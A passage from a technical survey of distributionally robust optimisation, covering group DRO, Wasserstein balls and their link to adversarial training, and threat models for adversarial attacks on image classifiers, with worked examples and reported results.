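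Even regularised networks overfit small groups more than large ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a handicap to each group's training loss that shrinks with its number of examples $n_g$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\Big\{\hat R_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}.$$

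Here $\hat R_g$ is the average training loss in group $g$, and the trainer tunes $C$ on held-out data. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while lowering average accuracy by 2.9 points, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. If $C$ is too large, training favors the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

### Is simple rebalancing enough?

A much simpler method draws from every group equally often and minimises the average loss. It needs the same group labels but no attacker. Sagawa and colleagues tuned all three methods over the same range of penalties and stopping times, with some extra tuning of $C$ for group DRO. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with standard errors in brackets.

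| Task | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the two image tasks, Waterbirds and CelebA, equal sampling achieves more than 85% of group DRO's improvement over ERM. The remaining differences are about two standard errors on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA, so the case for the more complicated method is modest there. On MultiNLI, equal sampling does worse than ERM. Its groups differ in difficulty as well as size, and weights based on size alone overemphasize the rarest group at the expense of the others.

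For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed set of weights always makes the group DRO solution a minimiser of the weighted average loss, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. For example, if three models have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two groups, group DRO selects the third, whose worst loss is lowest. But for any weights, one of the first two has a lower weighted average loss, because the smaller of two weights that add up to 1 is at most 0.5.

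Sampling the groups equally is a sensible first try. If the worst group still does much worse than the others, and its training loss is also high, adaptive weights could help.

In these tests, the researchers chose both methods' settings and stopping times using worst-group accuracy on held-out data, an advantage that a real project may lack. For Waterbirds, they could build a held-out set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. A random 20% of the skewed training data would contain only a handful of waterbirds on land, and choices based on so few pictures would be noisy.

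### When group labels are wrong or missing

If the labels merge two groups, the attacker can't weight them separately. Suppose the error rate is 2% on 90% of a labeled group and 40% on a hidden 10%. The group's overall error rate is 5.8%, which may look harmless. The strategy space doesn't include a deployment with many more of the hidden cases.

Approximate group labels can still help. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups instead of four. Accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick closely tracks sex in celebrity portraits, so the test provides little evidence about labels that are unrelated to the real problem.

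Without group labels, a trainer can use top-k DRO or CVaR, but Hu and colleagues' result applies again, and the attacker can put weight on mislabelled examples as well as on neglected groups. The trainer can instead look for groups in the data. Gandhi and colleagues describe a method for language models in which a second small network, an autoencoder, compresses the model's internal representation of each sentence and sorts the sentences into hidden groups (six in their experiments). The trainer averages the largest losses in each group and trains on the group with the highest average. Groups found this way are not guaranteed to match the shifts that will occur. Gandhi and colleagues wanted to reduce social bias, so they also gave the autoencoder information about which demographic each sentence concerns.

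### Group DRO for mathematical reasoning

Language models learn to solve mathematics problems partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. A standard method, GRPO, scores each solution by how much better it did than the model's other attempts at the same problem. It normally draws all problems with equal probability, so it keeps using compute on problems the model has already mastered.

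Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, add an attacker that reweights the problems. Their main experiments have ten groups, which they form during training from the share of recent trials in which at least one of eight solutions was right. A problem changes groups when the model's success on it has clearly changed. For each group $b$ the attacker keeps a running score of the average loss,

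$$S_t(b)=(1-\beta)\,S_{t-1}(b)+\beta\,\bar\ell_t(b),$$

with $\beta=0.12$, and gives the group a weight proportional to $\exp(\eta S_t(b))$. The trainer multiplies the scores of the group's solutions by this weight, up to a cap, and so leaves the number of solutions unchanged.

Because this score is a running average, one unlucky batch can't redirect the training. It also uses each group's mean loss, which stops common groups from dominating. If 200 problems have a loss of 0.1 each and ten have a loss of 0.9 each, the first group has the larger total, 20 against 9, but the model does worse on problems in the second. The exponential weights correspond to a softened maximum, as in the KL dual. Panaganti and colleagues show that with $B$ groups this softened maximum exceeds the highest group loss by at most $\log B/\eta$.

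In a small study on MATH, a collection of competition math problems, they measured the share of problems in the worst group that the model solved on its first attempt.

| Training | Worst-group pass rate | Groups with substantial weight |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.9% | no attacker |
| Group DRO without the steadier score | 37.7% | about 12 |
| Group DRO with the steadier score | 39.6% | about 24 |

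Without the steadier score, the attacker concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, so the others had little influence on training. Panaganti and colleagues attribute the last version's better result to spreading the weight more broadly. But two thirds of the total gain came from the version that concentrated its weight, and they give no margin of error for the remaining 1.9 points. They also don't report how they formed the MATH groups or the model size.

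The larger experiments measured average performance on several benchmarks. The share of problems with at least one right answer in eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the one with 4 billion, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the one with 8 billion. These useful gains are evidence about learning efficiency, but they don't show what happens in the worst group. Early in training, the attacker gave most weight to problems of medium difficulty and less to those the model never solved. This may be because GRPO's scores average zero over the attempts at each problem, which makes the loss built from them a poor measure of how often the model fails.

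Groups that depend on the model also change what the min-max objective means. When the model learns to solve a problem, that problem leaves the hardest group, so the group's average can stay just as bad even though the model has improved. To measure worst-group progress, a trainer needs fixed groups, such as topics or sources, and a separate test set for each.

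## Strategy spaces that move the data: Wasserstein sets and their exact link to adversarial training

A divergence ball lets the attacker make existing inputs more or less common, but not add new ones. If a hospital replaces its scanner and every image comes out slightly brighter, none of the new images occurs in the training data. The KL divergence from the training data is infinite, even though the change is small. A Wasserstein distance stays small because it measures how far the data have to move. One family of Wasserstein balls is the per-input strategy space of adversarial training, which makes adversarial training a special case of distributionally robust optimisation.

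### The cost of moving probability mass

To turn a distribution $P$ into another distribution $Q$, one can move probability from place to place. A transport plan $\pi$ lists how much probability goes from each point $z$ to each point $z'$. The amounts leaving each place must add up to $P$, and the amounts arriving must add up to $Q$. If moving one unit of probability from $z$ to $z'$ costs $c(z',z)$, the Wasserstein distance is the lowest total cost of any plan:

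$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[c(z',z)\big],$$

where $\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of all plans. A plan may split the probability at one point between several destinations.

The usual cost is a power of the distance, $d(z',z)^p$, and the $p$-th root of the total is the $p$-Wasserstein distance $W_p$. A larger $p$ makes long moves count for more, and in the limit $W_\infty$ is the length of the longest move in the best plan. Suppose an attacker moves one of four equally likely, widely separated points by 4. Then $W_1$ is the average distance, 1, while $W_2=\sqrt{16/4}=2$ and $W_\infty=4$. Since $W_1\le W_2\le W_\infty$ for any two distributions, a ball of fixed radius contains fewer distributions as $p$ grows.

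In supervised learning, a point $z$ consists of an input $x$ and its right answer $y$. The methods below all make the cost of changing $y$ infinite, so the attacker can change only $x$.

### The dual puts a price on distance

The attacker wants the distribution with the highest expected loss among all those with $W_c(P,Q)\le\rho$. As with the KL ball, a dual problem replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number. Here the number is a price $\gamma\ge0$ on each unit of transport cost. Let

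$$\phi_\gamma(z)=\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(z')-\gamma\,c(z',z)\big\}$$

be the most the attacker can gain from the point $z$ after paying for the move. For any plan whose average cost is at most $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(z')-\gamma\,c(z',z)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c(z',z)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[\phi_\gamma(z)\big]+\gamma\rho.$$

The bound holds at every price, so the trainer can use the price that makes it lowest. The attacker reaches this lowest bound by moving every point to its best destination at that price. If some points have several equally good destinations, splitting their probability brings the average cost to exactly $\rho$. Therefore

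$$\sup_{W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_P\big[\phi_\gamma(z)\big]\Big\}.$$

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) states this result for continuous losses and costs. The zero-one loss is discontinuous at the decision boundary, but the dual still holds for it if points on the boundary count as errors.

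### A limit per input and a limit on average

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, explain why a per-input limit corresponds to $W_\infty$. The distance $W_\infty(P,Q)$ is at most $\epsilon$ exactly when some plan turns $P$ into $Q$ without moving any probability further than $\epsilon$. An attacker who replaces each input with its worst version within $\epsilon$ follows such a plan, so the resulting environment lies in the ball. In the other direction, every environment in the ball comes from moves of at most $\epsilon$, and no such move can raise an input's loss above the maximum in its own norm ball. The two worst cases are therefore equal:

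$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{d(x',x)\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]=\sup_{W_\infty(P,Q)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

The left side is the objective that PGD training approximates, and the right side is a DRO objective.

A limit on $W_1$ restricts only the average distance that inputs move, so the attacker can leave most inputs alone and use all the allowed movement where it causes the most errors. Suppose a classifier correctly labels four equally likely points at distances 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 5 from its decision boundary. A point that reaches the boundary counts as an error.

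| Distance to boundary | Cost of moving the whole point there | Share moved, limit of 1 per point | Share moved, average limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | all | all |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | none | all |
| 3 | 0.75 | none | two thirds |
| 5 | 1.25 | none | none |
| **Error rate** | | **25%** | **67%** |

If each point can move a distance of at most 1, only the first point reaches the boundary. If the average distance is at most 1, moving the first two points to the boundary uses half the budget, and the other half is enough to move two thirds of the third point's mass. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) shows that moving the nearest points first is always optimal. The dual gives the same answer with a multiplier of 1/3 per unit of distance. With this multiplier, moving the third point gives no net gain, because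 the error adds 1 and the penalty for moving is $3\times\tfrac13=1$. The bound is $\tfrac13+\tfrac14\big(\tfrac56+\tfrac12\big)=\tfrac23$.

If the attacker had to move each point whole instead of splitting it, the error rate could reach only 50%. Splitting a training example makes sense because the example represents many similar cases in deployment, and an attacker can alter some of those and leave the rest. A $W_2$ limit of 1, which penalizes long moves more heavily, gives an error rate of 54%.

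A per-input limit suits an attacker who must keep every change inconspicuous, while an average limit suits a shift that affects a few inputs strongly. If a damaged scanner produces 2% of a hospital's images and changes each by 50 units, the average change is only 1 unit. A radius chosen for one kind of limit shouldn't be reused for the other, because an average limit lets some inputs move farther than the radius. In the earlier example, an average limit of 1 let part of the third point move by 3.

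The average limit also changes which classifier is best, even with zero-one loss, where a divergence ball makes no difference. In a Wasserstein ball, two classifiers with the same average error can have different worst-case errors, because one keeps its boundary further from the data. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, for a finite dataset and a small enough radius,

$$\text{worst-case error}=\text{ordinary error}+\frac{\text{radius}}{\text{margin}},$$

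where the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point that the classifier gets right. At a radius of 0.1, the classifier in the example has a worst-case error of $0.1/0.5=20\%$. The trainer's best choice is then the classifier with the fewest errors and, among those, the widest margin. A per-point limit of 0.1 would cause no errors at all, so it gives the trainer no reason to prefer a margin of 5 to one of 0.5. At larger radii, Ho-Nguyen and Wright show, minimising the worst-case error maximises the average distance to the boundary among the closest share of points. This is conditional value at risk applied to distances.

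### Conditions on the equivalence

The proof requires each input to have a worst version. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, which covers cross-entropy and zero-one loss.

If a decision region is complicated enough, the set of inputs that an attacker could push into it may have no probability under the usual definition. Pydi and Jog show how to repair the definition; for ordinary Euclidean inputs, they use Lebesgue measurable sets. The problem hardly matters when training a network, but they report that neglecting it has led to incorrect proofs.

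For finite $p$, the equality becomes an inequality. A $W_1$ ball contains the $W_\infty$ ball of the same radius, so the worst-case loss over the $W_1$ ball is at least the loss under a per-input attack. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2019), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, use this inequality to bound adversarial risk. The bound is valid but can be loose, as in the example (67% against 25%).

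The equality also assumes an attacker who always finds the worst change, which PGD may not do.

The distributional view also gives a lower bound on adversarial risk that holds for every classifier. For two classes and zero-one loss, Pydi and Jog show that the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can achieve equals the Bayes error (the lowest possible error without an attacker) for some pair of class distributions within the two balls. In effect, the attacker moves the two classes towards each other until they overlap as much as possible. The adversarial risk can be zero only if the classes start at least $2\epsilon$ apart.

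### A price high enough to make the attack easy

For a neural network, solving the attacker's problem exactly at a given radius is usually intractable. Sinha and colleagues therefore fix the penalty $\gamma$ and train the model to minimise the average $\phi_\gamma$. Training then determines the radius, which the trainer can measure afterwards.

A high price makes the inner problem easy if the loss is smooth in the input. Let the cost be half the squared Euclidean distance, and suppose that moving an input by a distance $t$ changes the gradient of the loss by at most $Lt$. The loss then curves upwards by at most $L$ in any direction, while the penalty curves downwards by $\gamma$. If $\gamma>L$, the difference

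$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|x'-x\|_2^2$$

is strongly concave, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it quickly. The training loop has three steps:

1. Draw an example $(x,y)$.
2. Start at $x$ and climb this penalised loss by gradient ascent. Sinha and colleagues used 15 steps. No projection is needed, because the penalty keeps the input close to where it started.
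3. Hold the altered input $x^*$ fixed and update the weights to reduce the loss there.

Danskin's theorem justifies the third step, and the unique peak rules out ties. Sinha and colleagues prove that the loop approaches a stationary point of the penalised objective at the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on non-convex problems. Training took five to ten times as long as ERM. The method needs smooth activation functions, such as exponential linear units. The common ReLU has a kink, so no finite $L$ exists. Finding the worst change for a ReLU network is also NP-hard.

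The dual also yields a certificate. With high probability, for every radius $\rho$,

$$\sup_{W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(x_i,y_i)+\text{sampling error}.$$

Suppose the penalty $\gamma$ is 5, the average of $\phi_\gamma$ is 0.4 and the altered inputs have an average transport cost of 0.02. Ignoring sampling error, the certified loss at a radius of 0.02 is $0.1+0.4=0.5$. This equals the average loss on the altered inputs, so the bound is tight there. At a radius of 0.05 the certified loss is 0.65, which is still valid but may be too high. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling error may be too large for security-critical uses. Even without that error, the certificate depends on finding the true maximum of the inner problem for every input. On the MNIST digits, at the penalty they chose, the inner problem was concave for 98%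 of the training examples. For the rest, gradient ascent could have missed the maximum and made the bound too low.

The certified shifts are small. At the peak, the gradient of the loss balances the pull of the penalty, so

$$\|x^*-x\|_2=\frac{\|\nabla_x\ell(f_\theta(x^*),y)\|_2}{\gamma}.$$

For a single input number $x$ with loss $1+\sin 3x$, the slope is at most 3 and the curvature at most 9, so a penalty weight of 10 on moving the input guarantees that the penalized loss has a single peak. With that weight, no input moves by more than 0.3, although the nearest point of highest loss may be 1.05 away.

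Networks are much worse in this respect. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) points out that even bounds on how fast a standard image network's output changes can reach a million, and that curvature is generally no easier to bound. With a penalty of a million, an input where the loss has slope 1 would move by a millionth, and the objective would be almost the same as ERM. Trainers who want a stronger attacker have to lower the penalty and give up the guarantee. Sinha and colleagues found that their method matched or beat other training methods against imperceptible changes but did worse against large ones.

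### When robustness is a norm penalty

For some linear models, the worst case has a formula. Linear regression predicts $y$ by $\beta\cdot x$ and leaves a residual $r_i=y_i-\beta\cdot x_i$ on each example. As with the linear classifier, moving $x_i$ by a distance $t$ changes the prediction by at most $t\|\beta\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. If the loss is the absolute error, each unit of distance therefore adds the same amount wherever the attacker spends it. The worst-case loss at radius $\epsilon$ is

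$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|r_i|+\epsilon\|\beta\|_*$$

for $W_1$, $W_\infty$ and everything between. A trainer who adds this norm penalty to ordinary training is already solving the DRO problem. The result gives one reason why such penalties help on new data, an explanation that Kuhn and colleagues also mention for other popular forms of regularisation.

With squared error, the attacker gains more by moving inputs that the model already predicts badly. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, prove that for every $p$ from 2 to infinity the worst-case loss is exactly

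$$\sup_{t}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|\beta\|_*\big)^2,\qquad t_i\ge0,\quad\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\epsilon.$$

Each example has its own limit $t_i$, and the attacker divides a common budget among them. At $p=\infty$ every $t_i$ equals $\epsilon$, which is adversarial training. At $p=2$ the best division is proportional to the residuals, and the worst-case loss becomes

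$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}+\epsilon\|\beta\|_*\Big)^2.$$

Minimising this is the same as minimising the root-mean-square error plus a norm penalty. If the attacker's changes are measured in the max norm, the penalty is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the method is the square-root Lasso.

Two examples with residuals 1 and 7 show the difference between a per-input limit and a $W_2$ limit. Let $\epsilon$ and $\|\beta\|_*$ both be 1. Without an attacker, the average squared error is 25. Under a per-input limit, the attacker can raise the residuals to 2 and 8, which raises the average to 34. Under a $W_2$ limit, the attacker can move the inputs by 0.2 and 1.4, which raises the residuals to 1.2 and 8.4 and the average to 36.

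Splitting an example's probability doesn't help this attacker, unlike the one with zero-one loss. As the attacker uses more of the budget on an input, each further unit adds less squared error, so it is best to spread the budget evenly over the example's probability. With zero-one loss, the error increases all at once when the input reaches the boundary. Earlier work on squared error had proved only that the formula is a lower bound, or that it holds approximately or in special cases.

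For $p$ below 2, the worst-case loss is infinite whenever $\beta$ isn't zero. An attacker can move a tiny share $m$ of the probability a huge distance $D$. The budget holds $mD^p$ fixed, but the loss grows like $mD^2$, so it increases without limit as $D$ grows. A trainer who combines squared error with a $W_1$ ball gets a useless objective unless the inputs have bounded range.

Stefansson and colleagues also show that the trainer can choose a suitable radius without knowing how noisy the data are, a practical advantage previously known only for the square-root Lasso and adversarial training. But the choice still affects the solution. If there are more coefficients than examples, a small enough radius gives the smallest coefficients that fit the training data perfectly, and a large enough one sets every coefficient to zero.

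For a neural network, the link with regularisation is only approximate. At a small radius, the worst-case loss is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\epsilon\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*^q\big]\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

A per-input limit penalises the average size of the gradient, while a $W_2$ limit penalises its root-mean-square size, which gives more weight to inputs where the loss is steep. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) uses this kind of sensitivity analysis to construct attacks under a distributional limit and to derive bounds on accuracy under attack.

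### PGD training and TRADES in one framework

The loss in TRADES compares the predictions for an unaltered and an altered input, so a distribution over single inputs can't describe it. *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) solves this by duplicating the input. Each example becomes $(x,x,y)$, and the attacker may turn it into $(x',x'',y')$. The transport cost is infinite if the second copy or the label changes, so only the first copy moves. PGD training applies its loss to the altered copy, and TRADES compares the predictions for the two copies. A third method, MART, also fits this framework after a small change to how it finds attacks.

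To recover the usual per-input limit, they make any move longer than $\epsilon$ infinitely expensive:

$$\tilde c(x',x)=\begin{cases}d(x',x)&\text{if }d(x',x)\le\epsilon,\\ \infty&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An average limit of $\epsilon$ then has no further effect, because every allowed move already has a transport cost of at most $\epsilon$. In the dual problem, the optimal multiplier on this limit approaches zero, which leaves the ordinary objectives of PGD training and TRADES. Standard duality theorems require a finite transport cost, so Bui and colleagues prove their own version for losses with an upper bound.

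Their training method replaces the hard limit at $\epsilon$ with a transport cost that rises steeply beyond $\epsilon$ but stays finite, so an altered input may go slightly too far if this raises the loss enough. In each round, the attacker takes gradient steps, with a pull towards the original input instead of projection. The trainer then lowers the weight on the transport cost if the average cost is below $\epsilon$, raises it if the average is above, and updates the model. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, for a large network on the full CIFAR-10 test set at a max-norm radius of 8/255.

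| Method | Standard version | Wasserstein version |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.12 | 52.98 |
| TRADES | 53.82 | 54.45 |
| AWP | 53.91 | 54.40 |

The gains are consistent but small. They were larger on MNIST when the attack radius exceeded the training radius of 0.3. At an attack radius of 0.375, accuracy under a PGD attack was 79.2% for the Wasserstein version of PGD training and 6.8% for the standard version, although a stronger attack might have narrowed this difference.

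It is less clear that sharing a budget across inputs produced the gains. In these runs, the multiplier that enforces the budget drifted towards zero because the changes stayed under the budget on average. By the end of training, 78% of the pixel changes exceeded $\epsilon$, but none by more than 10%. Repeating PGD training with a radius about 10% larger gave only a quarter of the improvement, so the gains may come from the soft edge itself.

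Bui and colleagues also tested Sinha and colleagues' method, which reached 4.5% accuracy on MNIST under AutoAttack, against 88.9% for PGD training. On CIFAR-10, lowering the penalty for moving the data raised its accuracy under attack to 45.2%, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 71.6%. Sinha and colleagues designed their training for Euclidean changes, and these tests used max-norm changes, so the comparison favours PGD.

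### What an efficient attacker looks like

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues study the penalised objective at the lower penalty weights that trainers use in practice, where the inner problem has many local maxima. They describe the attacker as a transport map, a rule that sends each input to its altered version. If two inputs could swap destinations and reduce the total squared distance, the swap would lower the attacker's penalty without changing the set of altered inputs or their losses. In an optimal map, therefore, no swap or longer chain of exchanges can reduce the total squared distance, a property called cyclical monotonicity.

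Ordinary gradient ascent treats each input separately, so it can violate this condition when the inputs have two or more dimensions. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ climb to $(2.17,1.98)$ and $(-3.96,-2.00)$. The total squared distance is 36.6, and swapping the destinations would reduce it to 28.0. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that an attack falls short of the optimum by at least the penalty weight on transport cost times the average transport cost that reassigning the destinations would save.

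They propose two remedies. The first lets each input in a batch switch to another input's altered version whenever that gives a higher loss after subtracting the distance penalty, and then continues the ascent. With large enough batches, this comes close to the best attack for any penalty strength, though images with thousands of pixel values might need impractically large batches. The second trains a network to represent a convex function and uses that function's gradient, which is always cyclically monotone, as the map.

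The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, with a Euclidean radius of 0.5 for the attack.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with a per-input limit | 90.05 | 50.26 | 659 |
| Separate ascent with a price | 90.08 | 48.86 | 1,320 |
| Sharing altered inputs | 91.39 | 54.47 | 3,612 |
| Gradient of a convex function | 91.41 | 57.71 | 4,037 |

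Both remedies improve accuracy with and without an attack, but training takes five to six times as long as with PGD. The results are far below the 87.28% of the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard because the researchers left out the extra data and other techniques that leading models use. Wasted distance may not explain the whole gain. It was tiny for every method on CIFAR-10, and another method in the comparison wasted seven times as much distance as separate ascent yet was slightly more robust.

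The researchers also tested the models on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newer sets of photographs of the same ten classes. The convex-function method scored 82.56% and 80.12%, better than the other robust baselines, but ordinary training did better still, at 87.12% and 83.14%. New photographs probably differ from the old ones in ways that a small distance between pixels doesn't capture.

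## Choosing what the attacker knows, and testing against it

With the same strategy space, an attacker can do almost no harm or ruinous harm, depending on what they know about the model. Against the linear classifier with 1,000 small weights, random changes of 0.1 typically moved the margin by 0.03, but an attacker who knew the signs of the weights could move it by 1 with changes of the same size. The table lists attackers from least to best informed.

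| What the attacker knows | How the attacker picks a change |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | At random, as in data augmentation |
| The model's outputs | By trying changes and watching the answers |
| A substitute that behaves like the model | By attacking the substitute and hoping the change works on the real target |
| All the weights | By following the gradient of the loss, as in PGD |
| All the weights and how the defence works | By following the gradient with an attack rewritten for that defence |

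The order is only rough. An attacker who sees a model's outputs can use them to build a substitute, but an attacker with a substitute may have no access to the target.

The labels white-box and black-box are too coarse for a written threat model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list what a defender might keep secret: the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, and any random choices the model makes while running. An attacker may know the distribution of those choices without knowing their values. If the weights are secret, the threat model should also state whether the attacker can query the model, and whether queries return scores or only a label. The authors consider a threat model credible only if the attacker knows at least the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. They also reject artificial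 limits on computing power, because a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows the classifier, both feature extractors and the transformation that the defence applies, but not the fixed string of secret bits that the defender uses in deployment. The attacker therefore treats the string as random and prepares for a range of plausible strings.

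### What one gradient costs without the weights

An attacker who has the weights gets the gradient of the loss from one forward and one backward pass. An attacker who sees only outputs can estimate it by changing one input number at a time by a small amount $h$:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{\ell(x+he_i)-\ell(x)}{h},$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. A colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers, so the estimate takes one call for the original picture and 120,000 for the changed ones. Mucsányi and colleagues use this count of 120,001 calls to show how impractical the method is. A more stable version, which changes each number in both directions, takes 240,000.

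At ten answers per second, a single gradient would take more than three hours, and an attack with 40 gradient steps would take over five days. The model's owner can also limit the rate of queries or block strange-looking inputs. The formula also requires scores, because if the model returns only its top label, a tiny change to the input almost never changes that label, and the estimated gradient is zero.

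The attacker can avoid estimating the whole gradient. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a shortcut in which the attacker picks one number in the picture at random, uses a few calls to find a good change to it, and moves on to another. An attacker can also train a local model to predict which pixels matter most. A defender therefore can't treat the 120,001 calls needed by one naive method as the minimum for an attack.

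### Borrowing another model's gradient

A substitute model can save most of those calls. The attacker sends inputs to the target, records its answers, trains a local model on them, and runs a white-box attack on the local model. The altered inputs often fool the target too, a property called transferability. According to Mucsányi and colleagues, this can work quite well, ideally when the substitute has the same architecture as the target. They add that only a handful of companies could afford to imitate a very large language model this way.

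Adversarial training produces especially good substitutes. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 image-classification architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions. For the main test, they altered 2,000 ImageNet pictures using four small substitutes of each kind, then tested eight larger targets of each kind on the altered pictures. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

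| Substitute | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Switching to robust substitutes made the attack stronger against both kinds of target, and much stronger against robust ones. This held for both convolutional networks and transformers. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, which gives them a shared weakness. Comparisons along a row are less reliable, because robust models usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. The attack also used a large max-norm radius of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet.

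A tester who tried only ordinary substitutes would overestimate how well robust targets withstand transferred attacks. The column for robust targets shows 48% accuracy with ordinary substitutes, but only 13% with another choice of substitute.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) treats the choice of substitute as a game between attacker and defender. In its experiments, the attacker does best when the substitute and the target are both defended or both undefended, so a defender who announces which kind is running helps the attacker choose a substitute. In one version of the game, the defender's best policy is to run an undefended model 11.73% of the time. Awad and colleagues' figures support matching only for robust targets, since robust substitutes also did better against ordinary targets. The policy also considers only transferred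 attacks. An attacker who obtained the weights could easily fool the undefended model whenever it was running.

In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who cannot query the target model. The attacker knows only a class of models that includes the target, such as a type of architecture, and has data similar to the target's training data. The attacker trains a network to generate altered inputs that fool a stand-in classifier, while the classifier learns to classify them correctly. The trained generator should then work against any model in the class. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its average relative improvement over earlier attacks of this kind was 29.9% against undefended models and 47.2% against robust ones.

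### Who moves first

In that game the attacker commits to a way of altering inputs and the classifier then adapts to it. The min-max objective has the opposite order, with the trainer fixing the model and the attacker replying. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so

$$\max_{Q}\min_{f}R_Q(f)\;\le\;\min_{f}\max_{Q}R_Q(f),$$

where $Q$ is the environment that the attacker creates. The difference between the two sides is what the attacker gains by seeing the model first.

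*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Half the data points lie at 0 on a line and have the correct label −1. The other half have the correct label +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each point by at most 1. Classifier L answers +1 only to the left of −0.5, and classifier R answers +1 only to the right of 0.5. The attacker has two moves worth considering for the points at 0, and the table gives the resulting error.

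| | Attacker moves the point to −1 | Attacker moves the point to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier L | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier R | 0 | 1 |

If the trainer always uses L, the attacker can win every time by moving the point to −1, and if the trainer always uses R, by moving it to 1. But if the trainer tosses a fair coin for each input to choose between L and R and keeps the result secret, either move succeeds only half the time. A fair coin is the best choice because, if L has probability $p$, an attacker who knows $p$ succeeds with probability $\max(p,1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=1/2$.

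If the attacker goes first and always moves the point to −1, the defender can choose R and the attack fails. An attacker who instead chooses the move by tossing a fair coin succeeds half the time against either classifier. When both sides toss fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a mixed Nash equilibrium.

The coin helps only with the data at 0. The attacker can move all the other points to 0, where L and R both answer −1, so the classifier gets them wrong however the coin lands. Over the whole dataset, randomising lowers the error from 100% to 75%, but a fixed classifier that always answers −1 would have an error of only 50%. The example shows that a secret mixture can beat each of its members, but not that the best defence here is random.

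### When knowing the mixture is no advantage

Meunier and colleagues prove that the two orders of play have the same value once both sides may randomise:

$$\inf_{\mu}\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu}\big[R_Q(f)\big]\;=\;\max_{Q}\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu}\big[R_Q(f)\big].$$

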